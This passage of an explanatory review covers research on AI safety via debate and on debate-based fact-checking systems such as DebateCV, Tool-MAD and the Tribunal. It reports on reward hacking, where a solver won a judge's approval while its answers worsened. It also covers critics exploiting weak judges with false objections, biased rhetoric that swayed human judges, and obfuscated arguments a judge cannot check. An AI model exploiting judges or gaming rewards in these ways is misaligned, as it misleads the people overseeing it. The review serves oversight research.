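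The wording of the judge's instructions also needs testing. Laddha and colleagues found that telling LLaMA-3.1-8B to be lenient cut its accuracy from 86.8% to 76.6%, but the same instruction barely affected Qwen3-14B, a stronger model.

A person is a better judge than an AI model when the models may all have learned the same mistake, or when the debaters and the only available AI judge are copies of one model. People are also needed when the decision depends on what someone wants, as in the choice between Alaska and Bali. If the dispute matters enough to pay three people, they should each record a verdict before they talk. Talking will probably make them more confident, but the added confidence shouldn't count as extra evidence.

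A person and a model can also judge separately. In the COVID-19 study, people were right 70.1% of the time and GPT-4o without a persona 69.8%, and the two agreed on 67.9% of the claims. If all three figures describe the same set of claims, both judges were right on about 54% of them and both wrong on about 14%. Their shared answer was therefore right roughly 79% of the time when they agreed, while each was right about half the time when they disagreed.

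Rahman and colleagues didn't propose this as a procedure, and nobody seems to have tried it on new claims. It would suit a fact-checker with too many claims to examine closely. They could provisionally accept the judges' verdicts on the two-thirds of claims where both agreed, expecting about one in five of those verdicts to be wrong, and spend their time on the other claims.

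## Whether more persuasive debaters lead judges toward the truth

Making both debaters more persuasive improves the judge's accuracy only if it helps the debater arguing for the true answer more than the one arguing for the false answer.

The Elo rating system, which comes from chess, makes this easier to see. Each player has a rating, and the gap between two ratings predicts who will win. If the debater with the true answer has a rating of T and the opponent has a rating of F, the judge sides with the truth with probability

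1 / (1 + 10^((F − T)/400))

Suppose the same model argues both sides. Its rating is 1,050 when it has the true answer and 1,000 when it has the false one. Training then makes it more persuasive by an average of 150 points, which the two sides may share in different ways:

| | Rating with the true answer | Rating with the false answer | Judge right |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 1,050 | 1,000 | 57% |
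| After, if the true side gains more | 1,250 | 1,100 | 70% |
| After, if both gain equally | 1,200 | 1,150 | 57% |
| After, if the false side gains more | 1,150 | 1,200 | 43% |

In all three cases, the trained model would win about 70% of its debates against the version from before training. Researchers therefore can't tell from a rising win rate whether judges are getting closer to the truth. To find out, they need to check the judges' decisions against an answer key.

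### Choosing the most persuasive argument

Khan, Hughes and colleagues (2024), in *Debating with More Persuasive LLMs Leads to More Truthful Answers*, used the same collection of science fiction stories as the earlier reading experiments and hid the stories from the judges. Two copies of a model argued for three rounds, with up to 150 words per speech. A program marked each quotation that appeared in the story, and the judges were told to trust only the marked quotations.

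The researchers made the debaters more persuasive without retraining them. A debater wrote up to 16 versions of each speech, and GPT-4-Turbo, without access to the story, picked the version it rated most likely to persuade a judge. A second method, in which the debater rewrote a draft after another model criticised it, worked less well. Neither method used the answer key.

To measure persuasiveness, the researchers held a tournament among 20 debaters, made from four language models with different amounts of this help. Each pair argued both sides of every question, so no debater won by getting the easier side. Each debater received an Elo rating based on its results. Each then argued against a copy of itself on a separate set of questions, and the researchers recorded how often the judge was right.

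With the best debaters, judges did much better than without help:

| | People | Language model |
|---|---|---|
| Unaided judge | 60% | 48% |
| Consultancy | 78% | 54% |
| Debate | 88% | 76% |

Guessing would be right half the time. The human result is close to the 89% that people reached in an earlier study when they could read the stories, but Khan and colleagues used only the clearest questions, on which readers would probably score higher. The researchers also trained 30 human judges over several weeks and kept the 21 who agreed most with one another and explained themselves best.

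Judges reached more accurate verdicts when the debaters were more persuasive. Models won more often when they argued for the correct answer, and this advantage was larger for models with higher overall ratings. The pattern held for other AI judges that had not helped choose the arguments.

More persuasive debaters may lead judges toward the truth because they are more capable, rather than because they are more persuasive. The best predictor of a debater's rating was which language model it was, and a more capable model probably also finds better passages in a story. When human judges chose the wrong answer after a debate, it was usually because the honest debater had argued weakly, often with badly chosen quotations. A debater who is better at finding evidence would avoid that problem. It is less clear that judges would reach the truth more often if debaters improved only by learning what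 judges like to hear.

Khan and colleagues mention two other limits. Their models' training favoured honesty, so the results may not apply to models that are good at deceiving. Without verified quotations, a debater could make up a different story in which its answer was correct, and the judge would have no way to find out.

### Persuasion without an opponent

The researchers made consultants more persuasive by the same methods, and the judges became less accurate. Part of the reason is arithmetic. Let t be how often a consultant with the right answer convinces the judge, and f how often a consultant with the wrong answer does. If consultants have the right answer half the time,

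accuracy = 50% + (t − f)/2

Suppose a single consultant argues for the right answer half the time and the wrong answer half the time, and convinces the judge in 80% of the first cases and 40% of the second. The judge is then right 70% of the time. If more persuasive consultants raise those rates to 95% and 85%, the judge's accuracy falls to 55%. If a consultant always convinces the judge, accuracy is 50%. In a debate, the judge can side with only one debater, so greater persuasiveness does not necessarily push accuracy toward 50%.

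For this reason, an experiment in which an AI system persuades people while nobody replies measures only how readily they accept a case when they hear no other, and cannot show what would happen in a debate. The same people might reject the case after an opponent pointed out what it omitted, or they might find the opponent less convincing and still accept it. The experiment is compatible with every outcome in the first table. It does show how much a dishonest debater could gain if the opponent replied badly.

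Khan and colleagues' comparison is more informative because they used the same models, and the same methods of improving them, with and without an opponent. Extra persuasiveness helped the wrong side more when a model argued alone, as a consultant, but helped the right side more when two models debated. Khan and colleagues suggest that earlier training had already made the models good at defending correct answers, which left more room to improve at defending wrong ones. The judge may also have been too easy to convince, since it agreed with the strongest consultants more than 90% of the time, as *Training Language Models to Win Debates with Self-Play Improves Judge Accuracy* points out.

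### Debaters that practised against themselves

In that 2024 study, Arnesen, Rein and Michael made the judge, GPT-4-Turbo, harder to convince by training it on people's verdicts from earlier experiments. Before this training, it agreed with consultants 72% of the time, although only half of them were right. The training also made it more accurate and better calibrated.

The debater was the 8-billion-parameter version of Llama 3, a small model even then. It first learned to imitate transcripts of debates by people and by GPT-4, then practised against itself. It wrote two versions of each speech, and the debate continued from both. The judge's confidence at the end served as each version's score. Training made the higher-scoring version more likely in future, but never showed the model which answer was correct.

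The fully trained debater won 82.5% of its debates against the earlier version, which had only imitated transcripts. The judge was right 4 percentage points more often when two copies of the trained debater argued than when two copies of the earlier version did. Consultants trained in a similar way convinced the judge about half the time, up from 36%, but the judge became no more accurate.

This is evidence that the true side gains slightly more. An 82.5% win rate corresponds to a lead of about 270 Elo points. The judge's average accuracy in these debates was 77%, and at that level, 4 extra percentage points correspond to only about 40 Elo points. The comparison is rough, partly because the researchers decided each win by averaging two debates with the sides swapped. Still, it suggests that most of the new persuasiveness helped the true and false sides equally.

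The debaters learned some good habits. After training, their speeches contained almost twice as many quoted words, while the consultants tended to quote less and repeat themselves more. The researchers also asked an untrained GPT-4o to judge. Its rankings of the debaters had a correlation of 0.98 with the trained judge's, but its rankings of the consultants had a correlation of only 0.51. Arnesen and colleagues read this as a sign that the consultants had learned quirks of one judge and the debaters something more general. But both judges are OpenAI models and may share weaknesses.

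Refutation seems to have contributed little. In double consultancy, where the judge reads arguments from two advisers who never see each other's, accuracy was 75%, 2 points below debate. Having an opponent may matter more during training than during the debate itself. An unsupported claim looks weak next to a well-supported one, so always facing an opponent in training gives a model less incentive to learn to make unsupported claims.

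All of this evidence comes from debates about stories that the judge could not read. Arnesen and colleagues note that Kenton and colleagues found a similar link between persuasiveness and accuracy on reading comprehension questions but could not reproduce it on other kinds of questions.

### Training on mathematics

In 2026, two groups trained debaters on mathematics problems, where the judge had the same information as the debaters. They asked whether a model that learns from the verdicts gives better answers, rather than whether a judge chose correctly between two assigned answers.

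For *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF*, researchers at Google DeepMind trained one model, about as capable as Gemini 2.5 Flash, to act as both a solver, which answered problems, and a critic, which attacked the answers. A weaker model, Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite, judged each exchange eight times. If six of the eight verdicts accepted the answer, the solver's reward was 0.75 and the critic's was 0.25. The researchers knew the correct answers but used them only to measure the results.

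In a comparison run without a critic, the judge accepted the solver's answers more and more often while the answers got worse. This is reward hacking, which means earning a reward without doing what the reward was for.

With a critic, the judge's verdicts stayed closely correlated with the truth for much longer. The solver's accuracy peaked at 74.7%, compared with 72.6% without the critic, and did not fall afterwards. Training directly on the correct answers reached 77.3%, so the critic closed about 45% of the gap. The 2-point gain is small, and the researchers say they overestimated its certainty by counting several attempts at the same problem as independent. They consider the lasting accuracy more important because, without an answer key, nobody can tell when accuracy has peaked and stop training there.

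They also tested whether letting the solver answer the critic helps. They weakened the judge by turning off its step-by-step reasoning and limiting its explanations to fewer than 50 words. With this judge, a critic helped, and a critic followed by a rebuttal helped more. With the rebuttal, training with the weakened judge almost matched the accuracy that the normal judge had achieved with a critic alone. In preliminary runs with the normal judge, the rebuttal gave no further improvement.

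This may explain why extra rounds made no measurable difference in several earlier experiments. A judge needs only a hint about where to look if it can work out the answer, but otherwise it has to decide which debater to believe. However, the researchers weakened their judge artificially, and a judge that is weak because it lacks knowledge may behave differently.

The debaters also learned to exploit the judge. With the weakened judge, the critic won some debates by raising false objections. In early runs with no length limit on critiques, the critic soon won on almost every problem. The researchers think that training through debate will usually end this way unless something restrains the debaters. They limited critiques to 50, 100 or 150 words, which kept the contest balanced but left the critic less room to explain a subtle mistake.

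Telling the critic to be honest did not help. The researchers instructed some critics to confirm correct solutions and others to make the strongest case against every solution, but after training, both kinds attacked in the same way because attacking earned the reward. The same effect favoured the truth when the researchers told the solver to give wrong answers. The solver soon gave correct ones instead, because they were easier to defend. An organiser who instructs models without training them can't assume that either result applies.

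The Google DeepMind paper describes a similar experiment by Wells and colleagues (2026). Their solver also became more accurate, but their critic exploited the judge more as training went on. Wells and colleagues used easier problems, most of which their model could solve before training, and limited how long it could think. The DeepMind researchers used harder problems and a more capable model. These differences may explain why the critic increasingly exploited the judge in only one of the experiments, but the experiments differed in too many ways to show which difference mattered.

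A better solver does not mean that individual verdicts are reliable. Training uses a very large number of verdicts, so a solver can improve even if the judge is often wrong, as long as correct answers receive more reward on average. Someone with a single dispute about masks gets only one verdict, which the critic may have won unfairly.

### Rhetoric aimed at human weaknesses

*AI Safety via Debate is Compromised by Cognitive Biases* (Liu, Rashkovan and colleagues, 2026) tests whether a debater can win over human judges by appealing to known biases, such as the tendency to trust an argument because it is long or sounds technical.

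One experiment used four detective stories with known solutions. In each debate, one side accused the real culprit and the other accused an innocent suspect. A language model wrote an ordinary version of the debate and other versions in which one side used one of four kinds of biased rhetoric. That side was right in some versions and wrong in others. The judges read the debate but not the story. Of the 369 judges, 72 read an ordinary debate and 297 read one with biased rhetoric. Each judged only one debate and earned a bonus for naming the culprit.

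About 59% of the 297 judges chose the side with the biased rhetoric. The researchers had used it equally often on both sides, so about 50% would have chosen that side if the rhetoric had no effect. They estimate the shift at 8.6 percentage points, with a 95% confidence interval from 2.9 to 14.2. None of the four kinds of rhetoric had a significant effect on its own, but each was tested on only about 75 judges.

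Two features of the design probably made the rhetoric look stronger than it would be in practice. The researchers kept a biased version only if it moved at least one of six AI judges toward the biased side and none away from it. They also left the opponent's speeches unchanged from the ordinary debate, so the opponent could not point out what the other side was doing. The experiment shows that an opponent's presence alone does not protect a judge from the rhetoric, but it does not test whether a direct reply would.

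The rhetoric appears to have helped the correct and incorrect sides about equally. Liu and colleagues do not report this comparison, but their published figures imply that judges were right about 60% of the time when the side accusing the culprit used the rhetoric and about 43% when the other side did, compared with 51% in ordinary debates. If both sides used it, the effects might cancel out, as in the middle case of the first table. No debate in the study had biased rhetoric on both sides, so this is untested.

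That 51% is no better than guessing. Irving and colleagues had expected debate to work only if judges were above some threshold of ability, and they left open whether people are. The judges fell below it on these stories, but the task was hard because the researchers had chosen the innocent suspect whom earlier readers found most suspicious. There were only four stories, and among judges who explained their verdicts, accuracy ranged from 29% on one story to 72% on another. The study also found a large advantage for the first speaker, but the speaking order was the same in every version of a story, so that advantage may partly reflect which stories were easier.

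### Who resisted the rhetoric

Liu and colleagues also looked at the reasons judges gave for their verdicts. Of the judges who had read biased rhetoric, 196 gave reasons, and eight of these relied mainly on an inconsistency in the story or the testimony. Only two of those eight chose the side with the rhetoric, compared with 119 (63%) of the other 188.

Eight people are too few to support a conclusion. The difference has a p-value of about 0.06 by Fisher's exact test, and the researchers made many such comparisons. Everyone in the study who cited an inconsistency had read the same story, the easiest of the four, which may have contained a contradiction that anyone could spot.

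Judges who relied on physical evidence were right 77% of the time, compared with 46% for other judges who gave a reason. But they were no less likely to choose the side with the biased rhetoric, and most of them had read one of the two easier stories.

After the verdict, the researchers asked judges which side had seemed biased. Of the 88 who correctly identified the biased side, 48% had chosen it as the winner, compared with 63% of the others. Noticing the rhetoric may have made them less likely to be persuaded by it, or they may have been quicker to call an argument biased because they had already rejected it. In ordinary debates, where the researchers had added no bias, 49% of judges still reported it, compared with 55% in debates where they had added it.

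Judges' confidence was not a reliable guide to the truth either. Irving and colleagues had suggested that it may be enough to know which questions people can't judge confidently. This would have worked well in Khan and colleagues' debates, where judges who were at least 75% sure of an answer were right 94% of the time. But in the detective debates, the most confident judges were right less than half the time. Khan's judges had weeks of practice and verified quotations to rely on, which most people judging a single dispute lack.

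Liu and colleagues propose having judges complete a checklist on the evidence, the logic and the replies to objections before giving a verdict, but they did not test this.

### Would a more varied jury help?

Another proposal is to use several judges with different weaknesses. Carro and colleagues report that Voudouris and colleagues (2026) argued for this on theoretical grounds.

Suppose three judges each have a different weakness, and a debater knows how to exploit one of those weaknesses. If the organiser picks one judge at random, the debater has a one-in-three chance of fooling that judge. If all three vote and the other two judge correctly, the debater gets one vote and loses. To win a majority, the debater would need an argument that exploits at least two weaknesses at once, which may be harder to find.

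However, voting can worsen a weakness that the judges share. If each judge chose the side with the biased rhetoric 59% of the time, the rate in the detective study, a majority of three independent judges would choose it about 63% of the time. Selecting judges who differ in age, politics and education would not help if they all trust technical language.

The proposal is plausible, but Carro and colleagues' panels provide little evidence for it, because their debaters had not learned to exploit any judge. To test it properly, researchers would need to train debaters against one set of judges and then measure how well their arguments persuade a jury of different judges.

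### Arguments that the judge cannot check

Even a fair-minded judge will struggle with an argument that is too long or complicated to check. OpenAI presented debate as a solution because the debaters can narrow their disagreement to a claim simple enough to judge, as Alice and Bob did with the primes. But this works only if the opponent knows where the mistake is.

In the mask dispute, suppose the cotton debater presents a calculation with 100 steps, from the spacing of the threads to the share of particles that get through. The opponent knows of a laboratory test that contradicts the result but can't find the faulty step. Each step looks 99% certain to the judge. If errors in the steps are independent, the chance that all 100 are correct is 0.99¹⁰⁰, or about 37%, so the judge should doubt the conclusion even without an objection to any particular step.

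A judge cannot rely on an opponent's claim that a long argument contains an error somewhere, because a dishonest opponent could say the same about a correct one. If the judge accepts this objection, no long argument can win, and if the judge rejects it, a debater can win with any false argument whose error is hidden well enough. The debater need not be lying, since it may not know where the error is either.

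Arguments like these are called obfuscated arguments, a term from a 2020 report by Beth Barnes. Michael and colleagues warn that if such arguments are easy to make and hard to distinguish from sound arguments of the same length, debate may not lead to the truth. Obfuscated arguments also undermine one of the original reasons for trusting debate, that a claim must be right if a capable opponent cannot refute it.

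The experiments with short stories don't show how serious this problem is, because a claim about a story usually depends on a few passages, and an opponent who has read the story can find them. Arnesen and colleagues acknowledge that stronger models might learn to confuse the judge in this way, even though theirs did not.

Judges can also go wrong when the argument is short and the opponent does find the mistake. Kenton and colleagues read 24 debates in which their strongest AI judge had chosen the wrong answer. Twelve were about logic puzzles, and in 11 of those the judge made its own logical error. The losing debater had often correctly identified the flaw in the other side's argument, but the judge did not use that information. The other 12 were about common misconceptions. In six of these, the question was ambiguous, and the dishonest debater won by choosing the reading that suited its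 answer. Clearer wording of the questions would probably have prevented those six mistakes.

Prover-estimator debate is a format designed to limit the harm from obfuscated arguments. In *When Debate Fails*, Guan and Hou trained language models to use it on long texts with checkable answers. Although they set the rewards to match the theory's assumptions, they describe the result as a case of misaligned incentives. A good theoretical design still needs testing with real models.

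For an ordinary dispute, the organiser can ask a debater with a long argument to name one step that the judge can check and that the whole argument depends on. The cotton debater might have to predict what share of particles a particular fabric lets through, which a laboratory can measure. If the debater can't name such a step, the judge should treat the argument as unproven, even if the opponent never found a mistake in it.

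## Automated fact-checking by debate

An automatic fact-checker takes a claim and returns a verdict without human involvement. Several now include a debate, and their developers report that they are right more often than a single model. But a system with a debate usually also makes more model calls, and sometimes reads more documents. Either could raise accuracy even if having the debaters argue against each other didn't help. So far, better evidence and a trained judge explain the gains more convincingly than the arguing does.

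### How DebateCV reaches a verdict

An earlier system called HerO rejected the claim that 52% of Nigerians live in urban areas, because one of its sources put the share at 36%. That figure dated from 2008, and HerO had also found a newer source that gave 52%. He, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Debating Truth*, built DebateCV in the hope that an opponent would catch such mistakes. It is a judged debate with a language model, the moderator, as the judge:

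1. Another program collects the evidence, and both debaters and the moderator receive all of it.
2. The first debater argues that the claim is true and gives the content and web address of each source it uses.
3. The second debater reads this and argues that the claim is false.
4. The moderator notes what the round added and what evidence is still missing. It ends the debate if the two sides are only repeating themselves.
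5. After three rounds at most, the moderator gives a verdict and a written justification.

The moderator chooses from the four verdicts used in AVeriTeC, a collection of real claims that professional fact-checkers have investigated. The verdicts are "supported", "refuted", "not enough evidence" and "conflicting evidence/cherry-picking". The last includes claims that are true but misleading, such as "Alice has never lost an election" when Alice has only run unopposed.

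### A claim with too little evidence

One AVeriTeC claim is that Daniel Andrews, as premier of the Australian state of Victoria, sold water rights to China. The evidence showed that Andrews had signed trade agreements with China and that Chinese owners held a good deal of Australian water, but none of the evidence described a sale.

The first debater argued that Andrews had created conditions that encouraged foreign ownership, and pointed to the water that Chinese owners already held. The second replied that he had promoted business in general, and that Chinese ownership did not mean he had approved any sales. The moderator decided that both sides were relying on inference, without direct evidence about a transaction, so it returned "not enough evidence", which matches the fact-checkers' verdict. HerO had judged the claim false, stating that the water was not sold to China, but its evidence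 did not establish that either.

Neither debater could argue for the correct verdict here, because one had to defend "true" and the other "false". The moderator had to detect on its own that a record of a sale was missing. He et al. chose this case to illustrate their system, so it does not show how often the moderator detects missing evidence.

An untrained moderator, the small model Llama-3.1-8B, returned "not enough evidence" for a quarter of the claims that deserved a different verdict. He et al. suspect that it did so to avoid contradicting either debater.

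### Training the moderator on synthetic debates

To correct this, He and colleagues needed records of debates about claims with known verdicts. No public collection existed, so they had models debate the 3,068 training claims in AVeriTeC, using the fact-checkers' evidence. When the untrained moderator reached the right verdict, they kept its justification. When it was wrong, they gave the debate and the right verdict to another model, the corrector, which wrote a justification leading from the debate to that verdict. They then trained the moderator on both sets of justifications.

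The corrector always knew the answer, so it could have written a convincing justification even if neither debater had made the decisive point. He and colleagues asked people with postgraduate training in journalism or communications to check 50 samples, and in about 95% of their ratings they judged the justification likely or very likely to reflect the debate accurately. The corrected examples also mattered most to the result. Removing them lowered the Llama moderator's accuracy on one set of evidence from 72.8% to 63.0%, while removing the other examples lowered it only to 70.8%.

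After training, the moderator wrongly returned "not enough evidence" for only 0.4% of the claims that deserved a different verdict. But a moderator that never returned "not enough evidence" would score 0%, so this figure needs to be read alongside the share of genuine cases the moderator recognises. Such cases are hard to recognise, and in a 2025 competition on AVeriTeC, no system scored above 0.1 out of 1 on either "not enough evidence" or "conflicting evidence".

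### DebateCV's results

He and colleagues tested the system on 500 other AVeriTeC claims, with the fact-checkers' evidence and with evidence that two automatic systems, HerO and InFact, had retrieved. In DebateCV, GPT-4o-mini played the debaters. The table gives the percentage of right verdicts:

| Method | Model giving the verdict | Fact-checkers' evidence | HerO's evidence | InFact's evidence |
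|---|---|---|---|---|
| One call | GPT-4o | 81.6 | 63.8 | 66.6 |
| One call | Llama-3.1-8B | 76.8 | 62.4 | 65.0 |
| Vote of three | GPT-4o | 81.8 | 64.4 | 67.2 |
| Two models cooperating | GPT-4o | 81.8 | 67.6 | 68.4 |
| HerO (one trained model) | Llama-3.1-8B | 80.4 | 70.2 | 67.8 |
| Debate, untrained moderator | GPT-4o | 78.8 | 65.4 | 66.2 |
| Debate, untrained moderator | Llama-3.1-8B | 66.6 | 53.8 | 56.2 |
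| Debate, trained moderator | Llama-3.1-8B | 83.4 | 72.8 | 73.6 |

The full system had the best result on all three sets of evidence, but without training, debate usually lowered accuracy. When He and colleagues tried four models as untrained moderators on each set, a single call to the same model was more accurate than the debate in 11 of the 12 cases.

The fairest comparison is therefore with HerO, whose model was the same size and trained on the same claims. DebateCV beat it by 2.6 to 5.8 points with Llama, and by similar margins with another small model, Qwen-2.5-7B. But HerO made its decision without the extra model calls that a debate involves, and it was not trained on the corrector's justifications. Researchers could test whether opposition produced the gain by training a second moderator in the same way on two separately written, neutral summaries of the evidence and comparing its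 performance with the original's.

The debaters' ability had little effect on accuracy. Replacing GPT-4o-mini with Llama-3.1-8B as the debaters lowered it from 72.8% to 72.6%, while training the moderator had raised it by 19 percentage points.

Many of DebateCV's correct verdicts also rested on evidence unlike the fact-checkers' own. AVeriTeC's stricter score counts a correct verdict only if the retrieved evidence is similar enough to what the fact-checkers used, which lowers DebateCV's result from 72.8% to 54.4%. The score compares wording, so it probably rejects some good evidence, but a correct verdict is of limited use to fact-checkers if nobody can trace the reasons for it.

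### Do the justifications help a reader?

The 36 people who checked the synthetic debates also rated the justifications for 50 claims on a scale from 1 to 5. They saw each claim and the retrieved evidence, but not which system had written each justification. DebateCV scored higher than HerO for its use of evidence (3.67 against 2.60), reasoning (3.59 against 2.49) and acknowledging uncertainty (3.07 against 2.22).

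DebateCV was clearly better, although 3.07 is only the middle of the scale. He and colleagues used only claims that both systems had judged correctly, so the ratings do not show whether DebateCV's justifications look just as good when the verdict is wrong, which is when a reader most needs to notice a weak justification.

### Looking for more evidence between rounds

DebateCV's debaters can't look anything up, so they never see a decisive document that was missing at the start. *Tool-MAD* (Jeong, Choi and colleagues, 2026) lets two agents search again in every round. One searches a collection of Wikipedia articles and the other searches the web. Each retrieves three documents and answers that the claim is supported, that it is refuted, or that there isn't enough information. After reading the other's answer, each agent can rewrite its search query before searching and answering again.

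The agents have no assigned sides and are instructed to reach a consensus, so Tool-MAD is mostly a multi-agent discussion. The discussion ends when they agree and both answers pass two automatic checks. The first is faithfulness, the share of an agent's statements that its documents support, which must exceed 0.7. The second measures how directly the answer addresses the claim. A judge steps in only if the agents haven't settled the matter after three rounds.

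*ART* (2026) instead ranks arguments in a tournament. The top-ranked argument may still prove nothing if all the arguments are weak, so this kind of system also needs a way to conclude that the evidence is insufficient.

Jeong and colleagues tested Tool-MAD on four collections of claims, with 200 claims from each. They also took away or changed the agents' search tools, which shows how much of the result depends on evidence. Both agents were GPT-4o-mini:

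| Search tools | Right on AVeriTeC | Average over four collections |
|---|---|---|
| Neither agent can search | 45.0% | 51.8% |
| Both search the web | 55.5% | 62.9% |
| Both search Wikipedia | 56.5% | 63.3% |
| One searches each | 62.0% | 71.0% |

GPT-4o-mini alone averaged 47.0%. Having two agents talk without evidence added about 5 points, and giving them two different sources added another 19. Having the agents rewrite their queries after reading each other's answers, so that a disagreement could lead to a better search, added between 0 and 2.5 points, depending on the collection.

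Two agents who each retrieve three documents in each of three rounds can gather 18 between them. The natural comparison is a single agent that searches both sources as many times as the pair does. The single agent in the study searched only Wikipedia, and on AVeriTeC it was right 24% of the time, less than GPT-4o-mini without any documents (33%). Jeong and colleagues attribute this to irrelevant or incomplete documents. Because this baseline is so weak, outperforming it is little evidence that a second agent helps.

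PROClaim is a courtroom-style debate system that retrieves evidence as the debate develops. According to its developers' summary, quoted on the website OpenTrain, it judged 81.7% of a set of COVID-19 claims correctly, 10 percentage points more than an ordinary multi-agent debate. The developers attribute 7.5 of those points to the retrieval.

### Discussion against a plain vote

Extra computation can also make a debate look better than it is. In *VeRA* (2026), a debate checked 195 proposed answers to 58 problems and wrongly accepted an average of 3 per run, while a single GPT-5.2 judge wrongly accepted about 25. But the debate used up to 25 model calls per answer, compared with one for the judge. The researchers attribute the gain to the extra computation as well as the exchange of arguments.

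In DebateCV, a debate with an untrained GPT-4o moderator used about 8,900 tokens (the word fragments that models read and write) per claim, seven times as many as a single call. The cost only about doubled, from 0.6 to 1.3 cents at the prices He and colleagues list, because a cheap model did the debating. They report a total of 2.1 cents, but that figure appears to count the moderator's input twice.

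The 2023 experiment by Du and colleagues, the origin of most discussion systems, has the same problem. Copies of a model gave better factual answers after reading each other's answers than a single call did. But if three copies answer, read and answer again, they produce six answers in total. A fair test would compare their result with the most common answer from six separate calls, a method called self-consistency.

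Pavlíček, Kotyrba and colleagues review experiments of this kind in *Do More Roles or Larger Models Improve LLM Fact-Checking?* (2026). Huang, Chen and colleagues found in *Large Language Models Cannot Self-Correct Reasoning Yet* (2024) that discussion did not beat self-consistency when both used the same number of responses. Tran and Kiela (2026) gave a single model and five multi-agent designs the same limit on reasoning tokens for questions that require combining several facts. The single model did best or about as well as the best, and the multi-agent designs caught up only when the researchers heavily corrupted the text.

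By contrast, Wunderlich, Kaesberg and colleagues (2026) found that discussion scored 1.3 points higher than self-consistency at equal computing time, though the difference was within their margin of error. In the same study, no setup using an 8-billion-parameter model matched a single call to a 70-billion-parameter model from the same family.

Discussion can also make answers worse. In *Talk Isn't Always Cheap* (2025), Wynn, Satija and Hadfield found that agents changed right answers to wrong ones more often than the reverse. This can happen when agents are free to change their answers. A debater assigned a fixed side can't switch, but the judge can still be persuaded to abandon a right answer.

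### Holding the evidence fixed

Most of those experiments used general questions or reasoning problems, but Pavlíček and colleagues made the comparison on fact-checking. They gave every system the same packet of evidence for each of 300 AVeriTeC claims. Each packet usually had eight passages and mixed the fact-checkers' evidence with passages written for other claims. No system could search for more.

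In their multi-role system, called a Tribunal, an advocate and a challenger separately propose quotations that support or refute the claim. A program checks that each quotation is in the packet. An auditor then reads the quotations, without being told who proposed them or what they are supposed to prove, and says what each one establishes. The program accepts a quotation only if the auditor and the proposer read it the same way, then applies fixed rules to the accepted quotations to reach a verdict. If it accepts none, the Tribunal abstains, which the researchers score as "not enough evidence".

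The models were open ones that ran on a single machine. "9B" and "27B" are versions of Qwen 3.5 with about 9 and 27 billion parameters:

| Procedure | Right verdicts out of 300 | Tokens per claim |
|---|---|---|
| One 9B judge | 186 | 3,754 |
| One 27B judge | 156 | 3,824 |
| 9B judge asked five times, majority vote | 196 | 18,678 |
| 9B Tribunal | 164 | 17,244 |
| 9B judge, overruled whenever the Tribunal reached a verdict | 195 | about 21,000 |

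For roughly the same budget, the plain vote was right on 32 more claims than the Tribunal. Part of this gap comes from the Tribunal's rules, which make it almost impossible to return "conflicting evidence", the right verdict for 45 of the claims. But on the other 255 claims, the vote was still right more often, on 190 claims compared with the Tribunal's 164.

The Tribunal did worse mainly because it abstained. When it reached a verdict, it was right 78% of the time, close to the single judge's 75% on claims where the judge chose something other than "not enough evidence". But it abstained on 132 claims, and the judge had been right on 63 of those. Using the Tribunal only to overrule the judge raised the total number of correct verdicts to the level of the vote, though it also replaced seven of the judge's right verdicts with wrong ones.

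The vote itself beat a single call by only 3.3 points (95% confidence interval 0.3 to 6.7). In an earlier trial by the same group, on 100 claims with retrieved web pages, a vote over eight calls to the judge gave 48 correct verdicts and a single call gave 50. Voting is so far not a reliable way to improve a fact-checker, though it is still the right baseline for a debate.

### Why the larger model did worse

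The 27B judge was right on 30 fewer claims than the 9B judge because it returned "not enough evidence" more often, 151 times against 93. One claim was that two named men had each received eight months in jail for throwing bacon at a mosque. The packet contained a report of the crime and the sentence, but the report didn't name the men. The 9B judge accepted the claim, as the fact-checkers had. The 27B judge returned "not enough evidence" on the grounds that nothing connected these two men to the event.

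The larger judge's interpretation is defensible, because its instructions asked for evidence of the whole claim. How often a pipeline returns "not enough evidence" therefore depends partly on how strict the judging model is, even when the evidence is the same. The result is no reason to prefer small models in general, because Pavlíček and colleagues developed the instructions with the 9B model and switched off step-by-step reasoning in every model. A larger model might do better with other settings.

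### What is left for opposition

The researchers also changed which model filled each role in the Tribunal. Replacing the models that proposed quotations changed whether the Tribunal was right on 8% to 10% of the claims, about as much as the single judge's results differed from those of the vote, which used the same passages in different orders. Replacing the auditor with a model of the other size changed 19% to 20%. As in DebateCV, the result depended mostly on the model that weighed the arguments, so an organiser with only one good model should use it in that role. The organiser should judge models by their accuracy on similar claims with known answers, because size was a poor guide.

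The Tribunal doesn't fully test debate, though, because its challenger never reads the advocate's case, so neither side can refute the other. DebateCV's debaters do reply to each other, but He and colleagues didn't give HerO an equal number of calls. Neither study compares a debate with replies and a trained judge to a vote by a trained model that uses the same evidence and the same amount of compute. Without that comparison, we can't tell whether opposition improves automatic fact-checking by a few points or not at all.

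### Testing a pipeline by removing the evidence

Pavlíček and colleagues also ran some of the systems on packets with all the fact-checkers' evidence removed, leaving only passages written for other claims. A careful system should rarely reach a verdict on these. The 9B judge still decided 43 of the 300 claims, and the 9B Tribunal decided 38, so the extra roles prevented few of these verdicts. With a 27B auditor, the Tribunal decided 25.

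One of these claims was "Being vegan for a year saves 365 animals". A passage about an unrelated story mentioned a prank website called React 365. Both proposers quoted the passage as evidence against the claim, the 9B auditor agreed that the claim came from a prank website, and the program confirmed that the quotation was genuine. The Tribunal returned "refuted".

Most verdicts in this test matched those of the fact-checkers, including 28 of 38 for the 9B Tribunal. Some of the leftover passages may have been relevant, and some answers may have been in the models' training data. Anyone running a pipeline can repeat the test on recent claims with known answers by removing the documents that settle them and counting the verdicts other than "not enough evidence".

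## Showing both sides to a person who must decide

A person who has to make a decision needs more than the verdict an automatic fact-checker returns. For example, a head teacher choosing between buying surgical masks for her pupils and letting them bring cotton ones wants to know which filter better, but she also has to consider the cost and how many children will keep either kind on, and she will be held responsible for the choice.

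Researchers have tried several ways of giving people conflicting advice and leaving the decision to them. In most of these, the advisers never see each other's arguments, so the results show how disagreement affects decisions without a debate. So far, disagreement has mostly made people more sceptical of all advice, good or bad.

### Following wrong advice and rejecting right advice

Over-reliance means following advice that is wrong, and under-reliance means rejecting advice that is right. Lu, Wang and Yin (2024), in *Does More Advice Help?*, gave people 20 tasks and an AI adviser that was right on 15 of them. An invented participant might respond like this:

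| | AI right | AI wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Person follows the advice | 12 | 3 |
| Person rejects the advice | 3 | 2 |
| Total | 15 | 5 |

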